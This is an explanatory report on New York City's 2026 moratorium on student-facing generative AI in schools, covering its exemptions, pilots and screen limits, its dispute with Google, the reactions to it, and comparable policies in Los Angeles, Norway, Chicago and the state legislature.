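- Each school may have at most five pilot classes, all in general education.
- A trained educator must supervise directly.
- Each student may join only one pilot.

The cap of five classes may be the tighter limit. With 30 students per class, a school could enroll 150, so the city would need more than 330 high schools to reach 50,000 students.

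The Mayor's Office and the DOE describe the time limits somewhat differently:

| Tool | Purpose | Limit in the press release | Expected use on the policy page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quill | Close reading and using evidence in English classes | 15 minutes a week | One activity of 10–15 minutes a week |
| Edia | Step-by-step math coaching that asks students to explain their reasoning | 20 minutes a week | 20 minutes a week, in class only |
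| Brisk Teaching | Guided practice with texts or videos the teacher chooses | 10–20 minutes, once or twice a week | 20–40 minutes a week, in sessions of 10–15 minutes once or twice a week |
| Playlab | Apps made for particular assignments, and checking AI output for bias and reasoning | Two assignments per marking period | 45 minutes a week, with two assignments per term |
| Intel AI-Ready Schools | Semester-long projects that use AI to address community problems | One period a week | One period a week |

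The DOE's figures for Brisk Teaching are inconsistent, because one or two sessions of 10 to 15 minutes total at most 30 minutes, not 40. For Playlab, the press release may allow more assignments than the policy page, since schools often divide a term into several marking periods. The DOE also calls its figures "examples of expected usage", which sounds less strict than the "no more than" in parts of the press release. At the press conference, Mamdani gave a simpler limit of 45 minutes a week in any pilot.

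Mamdani also said that "none of these programs are chatbots". But Gould (2026) reported in *NYC students face AI ban in new school year* that some of them include chatbots that help with reading, math and grammar. Mamdani may have meant general-purpose chatbots, because he then said the pilots would not bring in ChatGPT or Claude. Parents who heard him could still reasonably have expected no chatbots at all.

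### Screen time

The screen-time rules apply to a student working alone on a computer or tablet in class. Only the rule for the youngest children is binding.

| Grades | Individual screen time | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2-K to 2 | None | Required |
| 3 to 5 | Up to 30 minutes a day | Recommended |
| 6 to 8 | Up to 45 minutes a day | Recommended |
| 9 to 12 | No limit given | None |

The recommended limits would greatly change many classrooms if teachers followed them. American students average 98 minutes a day on school-issued devices, according to Gioino (2026), in *Mamdani to New York City kids*. Chalkbeat noted that some districts allow devices from third grade partly because state testing starts then and students increasingly take the tests on computers.

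Teachers may still use a computer or smart board to teach a group. The limits also exclude assistive technology, assessments, remote school days, and instruction the DOE has approved centrally, such as e-books, robotics and coding.

Hidalgo lists e-books and coding software as exempt from the whole policy, but according to the DOE's page they are exempt only from the screen limits. A fifth grader may therefore spend an hour on an approved coding program unless it includes a chatbot that writes the code.

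### Students with disabilities and English learners

The policy exempts assistive technology that a student receives through an Individualized Education Program (IEP), the legal plan for a child's special education, or through a 504 plan, which provides accommodations for a disability. The law requires the DOE to supply this technology regardless of its AI rules.

Ailish Brady, the mayor's education adviser, gave the example of students with severe cerebral palsy who type whole papers using a camera that tracks their eye movements. They may use the software for as long as they need. Her example fits the exemption from screen limits better than the exemption from the AI ban, because eye tracking does not require generative AI. Brady said a teacher who thinks a tool outside a student's plan would help can discuss it with the school's IEP coordinator.

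The moratorium is vaguer about English learners, who keep access to "necessary tools". Brady's example was Hello, a translation app that the DOE created for conversations between teachers, students and parents. The DOE does not explain who decides what is necessary for a student who has no disability plan. A teacher might not know whether a newcomer from Ecuador may use a chatbot to translate a science worksheet, or only Hello.

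### What teachers may do

Samuels said the March rules for staff still apply. Teachers may use AI to plan lessons, translate materials and draft messages if the product has passed ERMA. They may not use it to grade work, monitor behavior or make major decisions about students.

The March guidance also barred staff from entering private student data into unapproved AI tools, according to a correction to Walsh (2026), a Chalkbeat article that the Amsterdam News republished. City officials said that free tools must go through the review too, according to another correction to the article.

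The DOE later updated its policy page to bar gifts from vendors. Schools and staff may not accept free software that would normally cost money, so a company cannot get around the purchasing rules by giving a teacher a free subscription. The rule would not stop a teacher from using a chatbot that is free to everyone, but the privacy review still might.

### Three invented students

A fourth grader may not ask Gemini to write or illustrate a story, but her teacher may use an approved AI tool to prepare a passage for her to read on paper. If she reads an approved e-book on a tablet, the time does not count toward her recommended 30 minutes of screen time. The screen rules allow her teacher to type the class's questions into a chatbot on the smart board, but the DOE has not made clear whether this counts as student-facing AI. The ban on classroom software does little to stop her from using a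 chatbot for homework, though DOE officials told Gould that unauthorized AI use should have the same consequences as plagiarism.

Daniel is in seventh grade and has an IEP for dyslexia. His plan includes software that reads texts aloud and uses generative AI to rewrite difficult passages in simpler language. He may use it in any class, and the time does not count toward his recommended 45 minutes. His classmates may not use the AI rewriting feature. The exemption covers only the software in his plan, so he may not have an ordinary chatbot write his history essay. His teacher may not use AI to grade the essay either.

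**Aisha is in tenth grade and takes a career course in web design.** She may use an AI coding assistant that professional designers use, under her teacher's supervision. In English class, she may not use it or any other generative AI unless the class is in a pilot. She must complete the two lessons on AI and the longer course, and her school must tell her family that she is in an approved AI program. She has no screen-time limit.

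### The policy and the petition

The campaigners got part of what their petition demanded:

| | Petition | City policy |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Two years | One school year, which the city may extend |
| Grades | All | Ban through eighth grade, limited use in high school |
| Contracts | No new contracts for products or curricula that use AI | New purchases allowed after review |
| Data mining | Pause on AI products that mine student data | No separate pause; existing privacy law and ERMA apply |
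| Teachers' use | No direct rule | Allowed for planning and routine tasks, but not for grading or decisions about students |

Mamdani explained the ban's one-year length by saying that the city wanted time to evaluate the results and would extend or amend the policy if necessary. That is a good reason to review the ban after a year, but the city could also have reviewed a two-year ban halfway through. The shorter period makes it easier for the city to let the ban lapse.

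The difference on contracts may matter more. The city lifted its summer freeze on buying software the same day it announced the policy. Requests under $25,000 now need an extra review by the DOE's technology, legal and contracts staff, Chalkbeat reported. The Mayor's Office also promised to review every technology tool and bar those that were not "mission-critical to learning". A strict review could keep out many of the products that worried the campaigners, but it leaves the decision to the DOE, which many campaigners distrusted.

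Mamdani said families deserved to know that technology companies would not mine their children's data. He announced no new data rule, although some of the 38 products may stop collecting certain data once their AI is off.

The city went further than the petition by limiting ordinary screen time and banning grading with AI, neither of which Haimson had asked for.

### First reactions

The AIM Coalition called the policy a "step in the right direction". Kyle DeAngelis, a third grade teacher in Harlem who belongs to the coalition through MORE-UFT, told Mills Rodrigo that members were "overall very pleased" with it, though they objected to the high school pilots and the lack of measures for judging AI tools. In Fairplay's *Statement on NYC Public Schools AI Policy* (2026), campaign director David Monahan said the ban was too short, had too many exceptions, and did not address racial bias or AI's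 effects on the environment. The high school lessons teach students about bias but do not make the products fairer.

Kelly Clancy was more critical, saying the policy "does not significantly change the material conditions of children in NYC schools" because the screen limits after second grade were "easily ignored recommendations". She is right about the limits, but she understates the ban's effect, since many schools had been using Amira. She also said that high schoolers in the pilots would be "guinea pigs for big tech", and later called the pilots a "gift" to the industry.

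Some parents were relieved. Julia Jackson, a Brooklyn mother with two sets of twins in fourth and fifth grade, told Chalkbeat's *NYC back to school* (2026) that she could now "point to the rule" when she argued with her children about technology. But Keri Rodrigues, who heads the National Parents Union, called the policy "a political mess" and said parents had been promised a voice but received a finished policy.

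The elected officials City Hall invited to the announcement praised it. Council Member Lincoln Restler said he had received dozens of complaints the year before from parents whose children were talking to AI programs to learn to read. Council Member Rita Joseph credited the people who had signed petitions and filled officials' inboxes, and said government had listened.

Two other officials wanted the pilots postponed. State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, who had joined the coalition's first forum, and Council Member Carmen De La Rosa said the city was starting them with "no prior evaluation criteria established", according to BKReader's *Mixed Reactions About NYC's New AI Ban in Schools*. Their objection is strong because the city justified the pilots partly as a way to learn what works, but the DOE was still developing its plan for evaluating them.

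In a UFT statement, Michael Mulgrew backed the screen limits but did not want teachers to have to work out afterward whether their software broke the AI rules.

The technology industry's reaction was mixed. Julie Samuels mainly wanted more access for high schoolers. Jean-Claude Brizard, who runs the education technology nonprofit Digital Promise and once taught in New York, told Klein that the policy felt like a "knee-jerk reaction". Like the DOE in its March guidance, he worried most about poor children. Families who can pay already have an alternative in Alpha School, a private school in the financial district that charges nearly $65,000 a year and teaches academic subjects for two hours a day with AI tutoring software, Gioino reported. Alpha does not have to report its results to the state, so it is hard to know whether public school students are missing anything valuable.

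The moratorium has exceptions, though Richard Buery, a former deputy mayor who heads the Robin Hood Foundation, an antipoverty charity, objected to "a blanket one-year AI ban, without exceptions". The policy allows one of the two uses he defended, teachers generating lessons for parents to use at home. The other was faster feedback on classwork. Through eighth grade, the ban stops students from getting that feedback directly from generative AI. The rules are less clear when a teacher uses AI to draft comments and then reviews them, because the DOE forbids grading with AI but does not say whether that includes written comments without a grade.

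## How has the ban worked in practice?

In the first three months of the school year, some companies turned off the AI in products that New York's students use, but the ban did not remove generative AI from younger students' classrooms. In November, students who searched Google on school laptops still saw AI summaries. The DOE was still planning how to evaluate the high school pilots and forming the group that will advise it on what to do next.

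The DOE does not appear to have published figures on how many schools follow the rules. Officials had little data on how much schools used AI before the ban, so they would struggle to measure the change.

### The list of 38 products

Mamdani did not say which products the city would stop using or remove AI from, and officials named only a few. After more than a month of requests, Chalkbeat obtained the list and published it on October 23, six weeks after classes began.

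Reporters contacted the companies behind all 38 products. Several insisted their products did not use the kind of AI the city had banned. A few said they had already turned off their AI features and had the DOE's permission to keep operating in schools. The DOE said its restrictions applied to generative AI features that students use, not necessarily to entire products. It was still working with companies to find out which features they could disable.

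The number 38 is therefore a poor measure of the ban's effect. Schools could keep using some of the products without their AI, and other products may never have had AI that broke the rules. But the list could also be too short. Chalkbeat reported in September that it covered products with citywide contracts, so schools may be using unflagged AI products that principals bought on their own.

The dispute over the AI in the Into Reading curriculum may be about who uses it. City officials and the publisher could both be right if the AI only helps teachers plan lessons. The chatbot that the DOE built is the least disputable product on the list, because the department presumably knew what its own software did.

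### What counts as student-facing generative AI?

To apply the ban, someone has to decide whether a feature creates new content on a user's instructions, as NYC Public Schools defines generative AI, and whether students are the ones using it. The table applies these tests to some common features:

| Feature | Creates new content? | Do students use it? | Banned through eighth grade? |
|---|---|---|---|
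| Math program that picks the next question from a fixed set | No | Yes | No |
| Reading program that detects a misread word | No | Yes | No |
| Tutor that writes a new hint after a wrong answer | Yes | Yes | Probably, though the student gave no instructions |
| Predictive text that finishes a student's sentence | Yes, a few words | Yes | Unclear |
| AI summary above search results | Yes | Yes | Yes |
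| Quiz that a teacher makes with a chatbot and prints | Yes | No | No |

Amira is hard for outsiders to classify. It generates content if it composes a new sentence for a child, but not if it only detects that the child misread "horse" as "house" or plays a correction that an actor recorded years ago. A parent watching the lesson might not be able to tell the difference. The company could, but it has a financial reason to prefer a narrow definition of generated content.

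Some of the vendors on the city's list turned off their AI within weeks. Victor Lee, a Stanford education professor, told Education Week that schools would find it very difficult, and perhaps impossible, to turn off generative AI like a light switch. Jean-Claude Brizard of Digital Promise compared banning AI in school software to removing added sugar from food. "It is everywhere," he told K-12 Dive. But companies do sell food without added sugar, and labels list how much a product contains. The city could make it easier to remove AI from the remaining software by requiring every vendor to list its generative features before selling to schools.

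The city also gave itself little time. The day before classes began, Gould reported that experts expected the short notice to cause trouble for officials, principals and teachers, who had to make sure students' software had no chatbots. The confusion over the list in October suggests the experts were right.

### Posters, quizzes and slides

High school students complained that AI kept appearing in material from their teachers and principals. *AI wary NYC students say the tech is still sneaking into classrooms* (Gould, 2026) described several cases on October 8. Juno Hayes, a 17-year-old senior who loves to draw, returned to school to find a large AI-generated poster of the school's mascot, a hawk. Hayes pinned a note under it for other students to sign if they objected. Many signed, and the poster eventually came down.

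Sika Agbkou, a junior, said her computer science teacher used AI to write "exit tickets", short questions students answer at the end of a lesson. She thought this was hypocritical because students could not use AI in the same class. Yelani Joseph, a junior in Brooklyn, said some of her teachers habitually used AI to make slides. In a health class on reproduction, the captions on the slides were "genuine gibberish".

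All of this seems to fit the letter of the policy, because only adults used the AI, even though students saw what it produced. The DOE's spokesperson, Onika Richards, told Gould that staff could use AI for planning and routine tasks but not for "student facing instruction". The slides are harder to classify under that wording, because a teacher makes them while planning and then teaches from them. To ban them, the DOE would need a rule about what students see as well as what they use.

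Using the health slides may also have broken the rule that teachers are responsible for the accuracy of what they produce with AI. A teacher who shows a class nonsense about pregnancy has failed to check it. A ban on AI slides would prevent such errors, but teachers could also prevent them by reading the slides before class.

Joseph also said that many teachers used AI software to detect whether students had cheated with AI, and that it was often wrong. This could violate the rule against using AI of any kind, not just generative AI, for grading or decisions about students. A teacher who lowers a grade because of a detector's result has arguably used AI for both. But the DOE does not mention detectors in its rules for families. Agbkou said that two years earlier a teacher had wrongly accused her of using AI, and that her father cleared her by showing the teacher the history of her work in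 Google Docs.

These students are not typical of the city's teenagers. Hayes belongs to the AIM Coalition and was circulating a petition to remove all AI from schools. Agbkou and Joseph are active in the New York Civil Liberties Union's Teen Activist Project. Agbkou thought students were split about evenly between those who liked AI because it saved them work and those who worried about it. In a February Pew Research Center survey, most American teenagers said they used chatbots for help with school. All three students are in high school, so their experience does not show how well the stricter rules work in the lower grades.

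The DOE said it would train educators to use AI responsibly and look into any reports of teachers breaking the limits. Mary Vaccaro, a UFT officer, told Gould that no one, including the adults, had received enough training.

### The dispute with Google

The ban's biggest technical problem was Google Search. It shows AI-generated summaries, called AI Overviews, above its results, and its AI Mode lets users converse with a chatbot. A seventh grader who searches for the causes of the Civil War may get an AI-written answer without asking for one or opening a chatbot.

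Schools had reasons to want these features turned off. In July, Common Sense Media published a test of them based on 2,600 searches. According to PBS, the group found that the features did homework students should do themselves and gave some wrong and inconsistent answers. Google told Education Week that it could not reproduce many of the results and that its own tests had produced better answers.

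By early November, the DOE had disabled AI Mode and the Gemini chatbot on students' Chromebooks. Spokesperson Nicole Brownstein told Gould (2026), in *NYC schools’ standoff with Google over AI raises prospect of no search*, that the DOE had also asked Google to turn off AI Overviews, but they continued to appear. Two months into the ban, the DOE could not enforce it in one of the tools students used most.

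On November 3, Google announced new controls for schools. Phillips (2026), in *Designing responsible AI for learning*, presented them together with an expansion of Guided Learning, Google's AI tutoring feature. The controls are due to take effect in early 2027 and will work like this:

1. Google turns off Search, Gemini, Gemini Notebook and Gemini in Classroom for all K-12 student accounts. They stay "entirely off" until a school administrator turns them on, according to the announcement quoted by Schwartz (2026), in *Google To Turn Off Google Search For K-12 Schools*.
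2. The administrator can turn on each product separately.
3. If the administrator turns on Search, its AI features come with it.
4. If the administrator leaves Search off because the school bans AI, students who try to use it see a message that it is unavailable, as McNeal (2026), in *Google is making it harder for schools to say no to AI*, explained.

Mamdani accused Google of trying to "use its monopoly power to force AI into our public schools". Google replied that its changes gave schools "more choice, not less".

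Google is right about its separate AI products, which schools have to opt in to under the new controls. In August, before those controls, Google turned on a Gemini tab in Google Classroom for schools that already gave students access to Gemini, and some administrators learned of this only afterward, according to Common Sense Media. But the new controls would end New York's current arrangement, in which students can use Search with AI Mode off. New York would have to accept the AI in Search or give up Search.

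#### Google's reasons

Google gave a technical reason and an educational one for refusing to hide the AI summary at the top of a search page. Chris Phillips, its vice president for education, told the New York Times that "search and A.I. are deeply integrated". This explanation is weak. New York has already turned off AI Mode without losing Search, and Los Angeles has reportedly used another company's app to block AI Overviews, according to Merod (2026), in *How are schools responding to Google’s AI Search controversy?*. Google may also use AI to rank search results, but the city's ban does not cover AI that only ranks existing pages.

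Alex Bores, a state Assembly member who used to work for the technology company Palantir, said Google was choosing to maximize its profit. He pointed out that DuckDuckGo, a rival search engine, lets people turn its AI off. Zephyr Teachout, the law professor who signed the moratorium petition, told Gould that Google's policy violated antitrust law. She expected investigations, but no court had ruled on the question.

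Google's educational reason is better. The company said its AI will guide students through problems step by step instead of giving quick answers. Kevin McKee, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, said that AI models learn by default to do the user's work, while students "need to do the work themselves in order to learn" (Meltzer, 2026, *Facing a backlash to AI in schools, Google promises changes*). The trial of Guided Learning in Sierra Leone gives this approach some support, but students there worked in pairs while a teacher led the class, which is very different from a child looking up volcanoes alone. Google was also testing Guided Learning in Search only with selected American schools (Rojas, 2026, *Google rolls out Guided Learning AI tool to schools worldwide*).

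#### What a classroom would lose

The school system has 1.3 million Chromebooks. About 500,000 are assigned to individual students, and the rest stay in schools. Teachers post assignments in Google Classroom, and students write in Google Docs. Classroom and Docs are not on Google's list of products to turn off, so losing Search would not stop students from getting or handing in their work.

Students would have to do research differently. A teacher could give a sixth grader a list of websites for her report on volcanoes, or send her to the library. The DOE could also choose another search engine. But Ross (2026), in *How Will Google's New AI Search Policy Affect Schools?*, noted that districts would first have to check each alternative's AI features, privacy practices, and compatibility with their systems.

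Kelly Clancy welcomed the chance to teach children "the fundamentals of research" and suggested spending money on school libraries instead of Google. But she admitted it would be "incredibly difficult" for the schools to leave Google entirely. All three of her children have to use Google Classroom for homework.

The DOE could follow Los Angeles and block the summaries itself, though this would work only as long as Google did not find a way around it. It could also turn on Search and exempt it from the ban. That would weaken the policy in every grade, because most high school students are also barred from using generative AI in ordinary classes. In early November, Brownstein said officials were contacting Google to discuss the change.

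Naveed Hasan of the Panel for Educational Policy proposed contract terms that would stop companies from changing software without permission after the city had bought it. Such terms could help with future products, but they would not give the DOE a version of Search without AI if Google refused to sell one.

### The rally on November 11

Eight days after Google's announcement, the AIM Coalition rallied outside the company's offices on Washington Street in Manhattan, on the same day as protests in several other cities. About 50 people came, according to *New Yorkers protest Google's "A.i." policies for schools* (Pak, 2026), a sympathetic eyewitness report with photographs. The coalition had spent the spring pressing Mamdani to act, but at this rally one protester carried a sign quoting his criticism of Google.

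David Siffert, a newly elected state Assembly member, was not worried about losing Google Search and suggested that schools stop using Google altogether. State Senator Andrew Gounardes promoted the New York Focus Act, his bill to regulate screens, AI and other technology in schools.

Clancy spoke about a lawsuit that the parents of a 13-year-old girl in North Carolina had filed against Google the week before. They allege that she made plans to end her life after using AI Mode. The court has yet to test their claims. New York had already turned off AI Mode on its students' Chromebooks.

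Some protesters, members of Class Struggle Education Workers, also criticized the teachers' unions for working with AI companies. That morning, the American Federation of Teachers had announced that Anthropic was joining its privacy standard. Pak urged readers to ask Mamdani to cancel the high school pilots.

### Have the pilots begun?

Gould reported that the pilots had not started by October 8, and there was no public sign that they had started by the end of November. In mid-October, Haimson (2026) objected to the city's approval of the pilot products in *Problematic ed tech products now approved for use for NYC schools*. However, approval only allows schools to apply. In mid-November, Pak still described the pilots as planned. Late that month, the DOE was promising to send guidance to families whose children would take part.

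The DOE had also not published its "limited evaluation plan". It had explained only how it chose the five tools. Each had to pass the privacy and security review, and the DOE looked for tools that let students do their own thinking in writing or math, help teachers build their own AI tools, or support long projects. These criteria are reasonable grounds for trying a product, but they cannot show whether students learn more with it.

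A useful evaluation would not have to be expensive. Each school is limited to five pilot classes, so many schools will have similar classes that are not in a pilot. If a school wanted to use Edia, the math coach, in more classes than the cap allowed, the DOE could choose among them by lottery and then give all of them the same math test without AI, whether or not they were chosen. Without a lottery, the most enthusiastic teachers would probably volunteer, and their students might do better for reasons unrelated to the software.

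### The Technology in Schools Coalition

The city has promised that an outside group, the Technology in Schools Coalition, will help it decide what to do after the first year. The group is separate from the similarly named AIM Coalition. The DOE says the group's members will include students, educators, parent leaders, elected officials, advocates, union representatives and experts. The group is due to publish policy recommendations in April 2027.

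In late November the DOE was still "forming" the coalition and had not launched its website. The policy page did not name members or give meeting dates. Julie Samuels of the industry group Tech:NYC joined the city's task force in September, which is probably the same body. The listed membership categories could produce a group that mostly opposes AI in schools or one that mostly wants more of it.

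The coalition will have little evidence from the pilots by April. If the pilots begin in January, students will have used the tools for about three months. The Intel projects last a semester, so a class that starts one in February will not finish until about June.

Mamdani also promised that the city would meet with teachers, parents and students when the school year ended to decide what to change, according to the City of New York's transcript of his September press conference (2026). That meeting could consider the pilots' full results, but schools would have only the summer to prepare for new rules.

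## Have other school systems followed?

Los Angeles barred all its students from using generative AI on school devices the same week New York announced its ban. Norway had already imposed a near ban for children up to 13. There is little evidence that either copied New York. Idaho, Denmark and the US government have meanwhile encouraged schools to use AI.

### Los Angeles

On September 2, hours after Mamdani's announcement, officials of the Los Angeles Unified School District, the country's second largest, told a school board committee that students could not use generative AI on the district's laptops and tablets. The rule applies for the 2026–27 school year. It affects an estimated 378,000 students in all grades, according to Dale in *LAUSD students barred from AI use*. Students aged 13 and over could previously use approved AI tools after completing lessons on digital citizenship, K-12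 Dive reported.

For teenagers, the rule is stricter than New York's. A tenth grader in New York may use an AI coding assistant in a career course, but one in Los Angeles may not use it on a school laptop. Teachers in Los Angeles may still use AI. Neither Dale nor Blume (2026), in *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*, mentions exceptions for students with disabilities or English learners, but federal law would still require the district to supply any technology in a student's special education plan.

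For younger children, the Los Angeles rule may be looser in practice. The district relies on Lightspeed, a web filter that blocks any site or app it classes as an AI tool. The filter should stop a child from opening ChatGPT, but it might miss a chatbot inside a program it classes as math software. New York has tried to find and turn off such features product by product. The filter also works on a student's own device if she signs in with her school account, but she can avoid it at home by using a personal account.

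Los Angeles administrators imposed the rule on their own authority. In June the school board had voted unanimously to limit screen time, and the administrators saw the AI ban as in the spirit of that vote. But the board had only created a committee to recommend an AI policy, and had set no limits on AI itself. Kelly Gonez, who chairs the committee, thought the previous year's rules still applied. She and another member, Nick Melvoin, did not object to the pause, but Melvoin expressed "some discomfort" that the board had not authorized it. Since the administrators imposed the ban without a vote, they might also be able to lift it without one.

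The pressure came from Schools Beyond Screens. Lila Byock founded the group after her son's school penalized him for not bringing his iPad to gym class, according to Carrillo's *Several states — and the LA public schools — are setting limits* (2026). Axios' *Some San Diego parents are pushing schools to further limit screens* (2026) reported that the group grew from fewer than a dozen parents in 2025 to thousands of parents and teachers nationwide. It worked with the board on the screen-time policy, which ended the use of devices through first grade, and also called for an AI moratorium. Members came to the September meeting to ask for a moratorium and had to rewrite their speeches when they learned that one was already in place.

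"Perhaps our work here is done," one of them, Bridie Lee, told the committee. That was probably premature, because Gonez does not expect the pause to be permanent. The committee plans to meet until April 2027, when New York's advisory group is due to publish its own recommendations. Both districts have also changed their minds before. Los Angeles blocked ChatGPT in December 2022, a month before New York did, and by August 2023 its superintendent was considering looser rules, according to Mills Rodrigo.

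### Norway, Utah and Chicago

Norway acted before either American city. On June 19, Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre announced a near ban on generative AI for elementary school pupils (Reuters, *Norway imposes near ban on AI in elementary school*, 2026). It covers first through seventh grade (ages 6 to 13) and began with the new school year in late August. Pupils aged 14 to 16 may use AI only under a teacher's supervision (Jungco, *Norway Sets Strict AI Limits for Elementary Schools*, 2026).

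Norway's government was worried about basic skills. One in four Norwegian pupils reads below the minimum level that the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, considers necessary for further education and work, according to Universal-Sci's *Norway to restrict primary school pupils’ use of AI*. Chatbots probably did not cause the decline in reading, because the most recent international results at the time came from tests taken in 2021 and 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. But the government could reasonably worry that chatbots would make the decline harder to reverse.

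Utah's Republican legislature passed a law in 2026 that limits screen time and bans schools from using AI to grade work or make high-stakes decisions about students' learning. The ban on AI grading resembles New York's rules for staff more than its rules for students. *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use* (Klein, 2026) reports that seven states, some led by Republicans and some by Democrats, passed laws that year on school devices and digital tools. According to *The largest US school districts restrict student AI use* (Sequeira, 2026), smaller districts in five states, including Texas and Minnesota, also restrict or block chatbots like ChatGPT, though some allow approved products under a teacher's supervision.

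Chicago could adopt the broadest ban. By September, about half of the 45 candidates for its school board had signed a pledge to ban AI use by both students and educators for three years, according to Chalkbeat's *Chicago school board candidates sign pledge to ban AI use in schools* (2026). Axios' *School board candidates split on AI use limits* (2026) describes the pledge as covering only generative AI. Those who signed also promised to end screen time before third grade and to forbid collecting biometric data, including voice recordings made by reading software. Illinois Families for Public Schools, a parent group, wrote the pledge. The winners of the November election take office in January 2027 and would still have to vote for a ban.

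Janice Jackson, a former head of Chicago's schools, warned against giving up technology that helps teachers adapt lessons for English learners and students with special needs. "We shouldn't throw that out," she said in Walker (2026), *AI backlash comes to the classroom*. Banning educators from using AI would affect those students even if they never used a chatbot, because their teachers could no longer use one to translate or simplify a worksheet.

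The table compares these restrictions with two proposals described below, a bill in New York State and a model policy from Fairplay.

| Place or proposal | Grades | Duration | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | Ban through 8th grade, limited use in high school | 2026–27 school year | Technology in a disability plan; necessary tools for English learners; career courses and pilots in high school |
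| Los Angeles | All | 2026–27 school year | None reported for students |
| Norway | Near ban in grades 1–7, supervised use at ages 14–16 | From August 2026, no end date reported | Some use remains possible |
| Chicago (pledge) | All, and educators too | Three years | None reported |
| New York State (Carroll's bill) | Through 8th grade | Permanent | Diagnosis; teaching students with disabilities; staff planning and administration |
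| Fairplay's model policy | All | Five years | Legally required accommodations; products strictly necessary for a curriculum goal |

### Fairplay's call for five years

On April 16, the day of the AIM Coalition's first City Hall rally, Fairplay published its letter calling for a five-year pause on all student-facing generative AI in schools, from prekindergarten through high school, in the United States and Canada. The signers were 120 organizations and 142 experts, according to Fairplay's *Pause GenAI in PreK-12 Schools for 5 Years, Orgs and Experts Say* (2026). They included the linguist Emily Bender, the neuroscientist Jared Cooney Horvath and the Meta whistleblower Kelly Stonelake. Many of the organizations campaign on screen time or online safety, and several mainly fight human trafficking, so the list is better evidence of the alliance's breadth than of education researchers' views.

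The signers give most of the same reasons as Haimson's petition, including harm to thinking, mental health, privacy and the environment. They add that chatbots fill lessons with false information that teachers cannot catch, and that nobody has settled who is responsible when an AI product hurts a child.

Fairplay's *Coalition of Organizations and Experts Calls for Pause on Generative AI* (2026) is wrong, or at least far too general, when it says that students who study with chatbots do worse on tests than students without them, even when the chatbot does not give answers. One of its two sources for this is a news article about the trial in Turkey, but in that trial, students whose tutor gave hints instead of answers did about as well on the exam as students with no chatbot. Horvath also said in the press release that nearly every study of AI in schools "reports something bad", but the Stanford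 reviews include several studies in which schoolchildren gained.

Unlike the New York petition, the letter sets conditions for ending the pause. Products would have to improve learning without cognitive offloading and never replace a teacher. They would also have to "demonstrate absolute safety", which no product could do. Schools do not hold playgrounds or science labs to that standard. The pause could therefore become permanent, even if a product taught children well and did little harm.

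Fairplay's later proposal is more practical. Fairplay's *Model Moratorium on Generative AI Products in School* (2026) is a policy that any district can adopt. Under it, a district would do the following:

1. Buy no new generative AI products for students.
2. Within three months, stop using the ones it has and decline to renew their contracts.
3. Turn off the AI features in other software, and drop any product whose features it cannot turn off.
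4. Let the policy expire after five years unless the district extends it.

The model is also clearer than the petition about what it covers. It exempts conventional spell-checkers, programs that adjust lessons by fixed rules, and teachers' tools that don't process student data. A student may use generative AI if a disability plan calls for it or a healthcare provider says in writing that she needs it. Administrators can also approve a product in writing if students could not meet a particular curriculum goal without it. This exception might allow a chatbot in a course on testing chatbots for bias, but not one that only made an ordinary essay easier to write.

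### Bills in the state legislature

A state law could make New York City's ban permanent and extend it to every other district in the state. Assemblymember Robert Carroll, a Brooklyn Democrat, introduced such a bill on November 3, 2025, before Haimson's petition was online. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the education law* (2025) would bar schools from using AI in classrooms before ninth grade, except "for diagnostic purposes or explicit instruction interventions for students with disabilities". Staff could still use AI for planning and administration. The law would take effect on the first July 1 after it passed.

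The bill's definition of AI is much too broad for what Carroll seems to want. It covers any machine-based system that "makes decisions based on algorithms", whether or not it generates anything. i-Ready, which chooses a child's next math question, would probably count. So would a spell-checker or a search engine, if a court read the words literally. Amira could perhaps still screen children for dyslexia, but it could not tutor most of them. The bill also has no exception for English learners. Carroll could fix much of this by limiting the bill to generative AI, as the city did.

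The bill reached the Assembly's Education Committee. In April 2026, MultiState, which tracks state legislation, still listed it as introduced. Senator Robert Jackson introduced the same text in the Senate on April 30, according to the New York State Legislature. The legislature does not appear to have voted on either version. If neither passes before the two-year session ends in December 2026, the sponsors would have to reintroduce the bill.

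Newer bills deal with AI that teaches. In July, Senator Shelley Mayer proposed that every district adopt a policy against using AI-enabled humanoid robots as instructors, according to the New York State Senate. Assemblymember Carrie Woerner introduced a bill in the New York State Assembly on September 2, the day of the city's announcement. *An Act to amend the education law, in relation to humanoid robots* (2026) covers both robots and AI avatars. Mayer's bill went to the Rules Committee and Woerner's to the Education Committee.

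The third bill, from Assemblymember Yudelka Tapia, would matter more to most students. Schools would have to delete students' exchanges with AI after each session, and nobody could use them for advertising, profiling or developing AI models, The Post-Journal (2026) reported. This would settle the argument over whether a company like Amira Learning may improve its models with children's recordings once it has removed their names. But a tutor could no longer use a student's earlier mistakes to plan practice, and a teacher could not check what a chatbot had told a child. Tapia introduced the bill on July 31, and it went to the Education Committee.

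### Federal support for AI in schools

President Donald Trump signed an executive order in April 2025 on bringing AI into education from kindergarten through high school. He told federal agencies to expand training grants and classroom resources, according to Gioino. More than 250 chief executives, including those of Microsoft and IBM, have gone further and asked every American high school to require classes in computer science and AI. They argued that teaching all students about AI early would prevent a skills gap. New York's two required lessons a year for high schoolers are a very small step in that direction.

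First Lady Melania Trump appeared with a humanoid robot at a White House summit, where she described a robot teacher named Plato. It has not been built yet, but she said it would always be available and patient.

Other federal officials have been more cautious. In May 2026 the Office of the Surgeon General advised schools to limit screen time to protect students' learning and health. In August the US Department of Education told schools not to confuse educational software with consumer technology, but said that limits on devices were a local decision. New York and Los Angeles could therefore adopt their bans without openly defying the federal government. Districts that want more AI may not get much federal help. Education technology experts told senators in June that federal resources for using AI safely were inadequate, according to *A summer of AI bans in schools* (Merod, 2026).

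### Idaho, Denmark and California

Idaho moved in the opposite direction from New York. On March 19, 2026, five days after the Manhattan town hall, Governor Brad Little signed a law telling the state's education department to write a framework for bringing generative AI into classrooms. Six state senators had voted against the law, which took effect on July 1 (Idaho Legislature, 2026).

Idaho had no state guidelines for AI in schools before this law. It requires the framework to be "human-centered", transparent and safe, but leaves most details to the department. Senator Kevin Cook, a software engineer who sponsored the bill, said lawmakers deliberately "didn't tie down" the bill so the rules could change as AI did. In New York, parents attacked the DOE's March guidance for being just as open-ended.

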